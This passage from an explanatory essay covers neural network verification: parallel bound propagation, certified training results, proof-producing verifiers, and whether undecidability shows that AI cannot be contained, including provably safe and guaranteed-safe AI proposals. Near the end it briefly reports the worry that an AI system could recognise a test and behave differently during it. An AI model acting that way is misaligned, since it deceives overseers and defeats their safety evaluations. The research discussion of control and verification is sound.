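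*Tensor parallelism* divides the calculations within a layer. On a network with one such layer, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But for deeper networks, the implementation uses plain intervals for some intermediate bounds to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. The resulting bounds remained correct but became much looser. With 256 units per layer, they differed from the single-GPU bounds by less than a millionth for a two-layer network, by up to 5.6 for four layers, and by up to 792 for six, where they would rarely be tight enough to prove anything.

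*Fully sharded data parallelism* divides only the stored weights. Each GPU collects a layer's full weights just before using them and deletes them afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds were identical to the last bit, while peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. This version also works with branch and bound, and it produced one complete proof, for a CIFAR-100 classifier query that a single GPU can also handle.

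These results are mainly about memory. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights helped less. Neither method reduces the number of cases. If every split doubled the number of cases, doubling the number of GPUs would allow only about one more level of splits, even if the GPUs shared the cases perfectly.

### What has no ready counterpart

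Loop invariants and contracts depend on a person who knows why the program works. Katz and colleagues consider manual reasoning about large networks impossible because people can't understand the networks' structure. For example, the fourth layer of an aircraft network outputs 50 numbers, and no document specifies what any of them should be.

Bound propagation computes limits that contain everything a layer can output, so they serve as intermediate steps in a proof, much like loop invariants. But a tool derives these limits mechanically from the weights, and they don't contain an insight like "g is twice the difference between the largest and smallest inputs", which proves that g is at most 2 without any splitting. We know this about g because we designed it, but training doesn't supply such an explanation for the weights it produces.

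Network verification makes some use of contracts. The developers of NeuralSAT have published a method that verifies a network in parts, using assumptions and guarantees, but it doesn't provide a ready way to find out what a layer in an existing network is for.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

Programmers can avoid code that a verifier can't handle, and something similar is possible for networks. Consider a function that leaves x unchanged between 0 and 1, and replaces smaller values with 0 and larger ones with 1. Two ReLU networks for it are

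- max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)
- 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x)).

For x between 0 and 2, intervals give a range of −1 to 2 for the first network and the exact range, 0 to 1, for the second. Baader and colleagues use the second form as a building block to prove that every monotone, continuous, piecewise linear function of one variable has a network for which intervals are exact.

Training can push an image classifier's weights in the same direction, although nobody writes them by hand in this way. *Certified training* computes bounds on how badly the network could do if every pixel changed by up to a given amount, then adjusts the weights to improve this worst case. The best methods rely on plain intervals. Tighter relaxations make the optimisation harder and have usually led to worse networks. But training with intervals restricts the weights strongly, which lowers accuracy.

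Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with a recent method of this kind. Accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the percentage for which α,β-CROWN also proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no allowed change to the image changes that label. Each network had 10,000 test images, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

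| Images and allowed change per pixel value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

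Classifiers trained only for accuracy commonly label about 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, though often with larger networks. By that rough comparison, certified training lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points for the smaller changes and almost 40 for the larger ones. The two CIFAR-10 settings can be compared more directly because they use the same network design. Training the standard network for changes of 8 instead of 2 lowered its accuracy by 26 points, while timeouts fell from 658 to 134. That drop may be partly because larger changes make counterexamples easier to find.

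The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. For changes of 2, the wide network has a certified accuracy of 60.3 percent and the standard one 66.0 percent. If the verifier had finished every query, these figures could have been as high as 74.6 and 72.6 percent, respectively. The wide network might therefore be more robust and score lower only because it is harder to verify.

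## Is NP-hardness at large scale better than undecidability?

NP-hardness is better than undecidability, but for reasons that have little to do with speed. Someone verifying a ReLU network doesn't have to invent an invariant and can calculate in advance an upper bound on the length of a proof. The guarantee that the search will end is much less useful, because a network with 300 ReLUs may have 2^300 cases. Neither NP-hardness nor undecidability determines how hard a particular system is to verify, although people arguing about AI safety sometimes assume that undecidability does.

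### How long can a proof be?

If a program breaks a rule, the run that breaks it is a witness, but no computable function of the program's length limits how long that run can be. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a Turing machine with only six states that runs for more than 10^36534 steps before stopping. If the rule were that the machine must never stop, nobody could find the violation by running it. By contrast, a ReLU network that breaks a linear rule always has a witness with polynomially many digits, which can be checked by running the network once.

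Every safe ReLU network has a safety proof of at most exponential length, because splitting on every ReLU of a network with k ReLUs gives at most 2^k cases, and each has a short proof that it contains no violation. Safety proofs for programs have no computable length limit, even if we consider only claims that a given sound proof system can prove.

To see why, suppose that whenever the system can prove that a program never prints 1, it has a proof no longer than some computable limit. We could write a program D that tries every proof up to that limit for the claim "D never prints 1". If D finds one, it prints 1. Otherwise it prints 0 and stops. A sound system can't have such a proof within the limit, because D would find it and make the claim false. So D prints 0 and stops. But a record of this finite run proves that D never prints 1, so the system can prove the claim. By assumption it then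 has a proof within the limit, which is a contradiction.

An exponential limit is still a weak guarantee. Unless NP = coNP, some safe networks have no short safety proof in any proof system that a computer can check quickly. One common kind of proof splits on ReLUs until the triangle relaxation settles every case, and it can grow exponentially even if NP = coNP. Suppose we add the outputs of ten separate copies of the three-input network g and require the total to be at most 20.5. The true maximum is 20. The relaxation gives an upper limit of 3 for each copy until the splits have put its three inputs in order, and 2 after that. A case is therefore finished only when the inputs of all ten copies are in order, so the proof needs at least 6^10 cases, or about 60 million. A person could prove with six cases that g is at most 2 and then multiply by ten, but this kind of proof can't reuse a result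 about one copy for the others.

### Proofs that a simple program can check

A verifier is a complicated program that may contain bugs, so it helps if it outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The proof is a tree of the verifier's case splits, and each leaf contains a list of multipliers called a Farkas vector. Multiplying the network's equations by these numbers and adding the results gives an equation that can't hold within the variables' known bounds.

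In one of their examples, a ReLU receives z = x1 − x2, where x1 is between 2 and 3 and x2 is between −1 and 1. One leaf covers the case where this ReLU is inactive, so z is at most 0. Multiplying the equation x1 − x2 − z = 0 by −1 gives −x1 + x2 + z = 0. But the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so the case is impossible.

The checker confirms that every split covers both cases and then does the arithmetic at each leaf, which requires no division. Users still have to trust the checker, but no longer the verifier. The leaves can also be small, since *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that, in d dimensions, a contradiction never needs more than d + 1 of the constraints. However, the number of leaves can grow exponentially.

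Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries about the aircraft networks. Marabou classified 113 as safe, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per proof. Producing the proofs added 5.7 percent to the running time on average. The checker accepted every leaf in 97 of the 113 proofs and rejected 77 leaves in the others, probably because of rounding errors. An SMT solver with exact arithmetic then confirmed that each rejected leaf was safe, taking under 20 seconds per leaf.

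Memory was a bigger problem. As it searches, a verifier records many intermediate bounds on variables, each with its own vector, and the final proof may not need them. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that 57 of the 180 aircraft queries ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. Their simplest method for deleting unused bounds prevented this in every case and raised the number of solved queries from 123 to 151. The other 29 timed out after five hours.

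The table shows averages for three of their benchmarks, before and after a more thorough method removed unnecessary facts. It includes only queries that every method solved.

| Networks | ReLUs per network | Vectors in the proof | After removal | Checking time | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
| Control systems | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 3 s |
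| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |

The largest network has the fewest vectors, although they take the longest to check. These proofs are far shorter than the worst case allows, but the sample is biased towards short proofs because a query whose proof is too long never finishes. Of the competition benchmarks, the study also included only those that the proof-producing version of Marabou could handle reasonably well. This approach has not been able to handle much larger networks. *TorchLean* (2026) describes certificate checking in the proof assistant Lean, but its reimplementation of α,β-CROWN's full search was still unfinished.

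### Is a guarantee of stopping worth anything?

The guarantee that the search will end has very little practical value by itself. A computer solving a billion linear programs per second since the Big Bang would have solved about 4 × 10^26 by now, far fewer than the 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) in the full search. For anyone who needs an answer this year, a search of that length is no more useful than one that never ends.

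The worst case can greatly overestimate the size of a proof. The aircraft proofs needed only about 13,000 leaves on average. They were this short because bounds happened to settle most of the ReLUs early, which decidability doesn't explain. Program verifiers also succeed on many individual programs, although the general problem is undecidable.

Decidability also helps because the possible case splits in a network are all fixed before verification starts, so the verifier can always continue without a new idea. Proving something about an unbounded loop requires a person or a tool to find an invariant, and no algorithm can do that for every program. If a network verifier runs out of time after proving 90 percent of the input region safe, that part remains proved, whereas checking the first million iterations of an unbounded loop still leaves infinitely many unchecked.

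However, software verification can also be guaranteed to stop, because real computers have finite memory and therefore finitely many states. For a program with n true/false variables, which may contain loops and read new inputs as it runs, deciding whether it can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. Large programs are still hard to verify because they usually have far too many states.

The comparison still slightly favours networks, because PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger. A program can have a 64-bit counter that increases by one each step and causes an error when every bit is 1. At a billion steps per second, the program would take about 585 years to reach the error. A feedforward network can't delay a violation like this, because every input passes through each layer once. The network loses this advantage if it runs in a loop.

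Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, answer the point about finite memory differently. They argue that verifying a computer would take a much larger computer, which only an even larger one could verify, and so on. This overstates the memory required. We can check a program without inputs by running it and counting the steps, which takes roughly twice the program's memory. For a program with inputs, a method that Walter Savitch published in 1970 needs roughly the square of the program's memory. The main obstacle is time. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of possibilities to about 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000, but checking even 2^80 at a billion per second would take 38 million years.

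### Chosen programs and trained networks

Undecidability means that no algorithm can decide correctness for every program, but engineers only need to verify the programs they choose to write. Such a program can be easier to verify than a ReLU network, even though network verification is decidable. Programmers usually know why their program should work, whereas training produces weights without an explanation of why they should work.

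One reply is that people can choose networks too, by training them to be easy to verify. So far, this has made them much less accurate. Another reply is that most existing software wasn't written for verification either, yet AI systems have proved memory safety for many libraries. But the programmers of those libraries usually had a reason to expect an array index to stay in range, and a prover can often recover that reason from the code. A trained network may also contain structure that would allow a short proof, as the network g does, but there is no general method for finding it. The objection therefore remains largely unanswered, and it doesn't depend on the difference between undecidability and NP-completeness.

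### What should the network do?

Both theorems assume that someone has written down the rule to be checked. Even if P = NP and an algorithm could settle every reachability query in seconds, it couldn't check a rule that nobody can state formally, such as "the classifier always recognises pedestrians".

Bollig points out that specifications for programs are often natural, such as that a program stops or never reaches a deadlock, where processes wait for each other forever. A feedforward ReLU network satisfies both automatically, so the easiest specifications leave nothing to prove, and the remaining ones depend on the network's task. Robustness is popular partly because it can be stated without defining the task, but it doesn't ensure that the network's labels are correct, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust.

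Even unlimited computing power would therefore leave a large part of the problem unsolved. Conversely, some important rules are easy to write but take a lot of computation to prove. The aircraft rules need only a few inequalities each, yet Reluplex timed out on some of them.

### Does undecidability show that AI can't be contained?

Alfonseca and colleagues use undecidability to argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

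Alfonseca and colleagues' proof uses the construction from the proof of Rice's theorem, with harm as the property. A program runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then carries out a harmful action, so it causes harm if and only if the machine halts. To apply the result to AI, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and has at least one harmful action available.

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. They compare this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement. They add that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI uncontainable, notes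 that the impossibility proof covers only arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that restricting the class of programs won't help, because a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. But seL4 has been verified, and it is written in C, also a general-purpose language. Running arbitrary programs doesn't rule out a proof either. The xv6 kernel runs them, and its proof of isolation holds whatever they do. The question is whether an arbitrary program can reach a harmful action without first passing a check.

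Their definition of containment also goes beyond safety by requiring the control strategy to allow every harmless action. A guard that blocks everything it can't prove harmless never lets a harmful action through, provided its proofs are sound and its model of harm is right. The theorem implies only that such a guard must sometimes block a harmless action. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any practical method will have some positive error rate, but all of those errors can be false alarms. An AI behind such a guard might be too restricted to be useful, which is a serious concern, but the theorem doesn't establish how many harmless actions the guard would block.

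A more recent version of the argument has the same weakness. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in April 2026, uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. Undecidability implies that no single method can predict everything about all such systems, but a particular system may still be predictable in the respects that matter for safety.

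Verification questions about a language model are decidable if the model has fixed precision and a limit on the length of its text. Even so, verification may never work for a large language model. A given network may still be verifiable even though the general problem is NP-hard.

### Running only what comes with a proof

If no algorithm can judge every program, one can instead refuse to run any program that comes without a proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes this as the basis for controlling AI that is at least as capable as humans. AI systems would discover useful algorithms, write them as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and run only code whose proof passes. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of networks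 such as language models look too messy to verify.

Undecidability doesn't block this plan, since checking a given proof is decidable. The NP-hardness of network verification also matters less if no network is deployed. However, the hardware will reject safe programs that nobody has proved safe. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing the code and proving it correct to be the two really hard steps, and AI systems have since made a lot of progress on both. It is much less clear whether ordinary code can do what a large network does. Writing specifications may also be harder than Tegmark and Omohundro suggest. They call it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but even the main theorem about the small xv6 kernel depends on 630 definitions.

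Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a broader family of methods with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within the model. If the verifier can't find a proof, it may give an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computing time. This makes the worst-case theorems less of an obstacle, because finding a useful bound on probability can take much less computation than proving a claim about every input. But bounds from testing alone assume that later inputs resemble the tested ones. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if a system can recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is one reason they want an explicit model of the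 world.

Melo and colleagues describe a way to avoid verifying the network. A separate function checks each output before it takes effect, and the system replaces any output that fails the check with one that passes. For the aircraft rule, this would mean overriding "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is close and straight ahead. A few comparisons per piece of advice would then guarantee the rule without a proof about all inputs. But the replacement must also be safe, since the wrong turn could cause a collision. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty is defining the checking function.

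The judge can only act on a network that halts, so they also want a guarantee that AI systems halt. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system safe, but claim it makes safety and other properties decidable. This is true only if the number of steps or the set of possible inputs has a fixed limit. For example, suppose a program reads a number n, runs some other program M for n steps, and prints 1 if M has halted and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but deciding whether it ever prints 1 means deciding whether M halts.

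One of their proposals, a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps, provides the necessary limit. Another is to give the AI a utility function in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any reward. That makes stopping the best choice for a system that maximises this function, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained system will stop.

Sceptics such as Andrew Dickson, who criticised these plans in 2024, doubt that a proof can guarantee much about the physical world. A proof covers a mathematical model, and for many feared dangers, nobody has an accurate enough model or can measure the starting conditions. Better provers and faster algorithms don't solve this problem. Even the aircraft proofs apply only to the distances and angles the network receives. If a sensor puts the intruder in the wrong place, the network can satisfy the rule and still send the aircraft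 towards the intruder.
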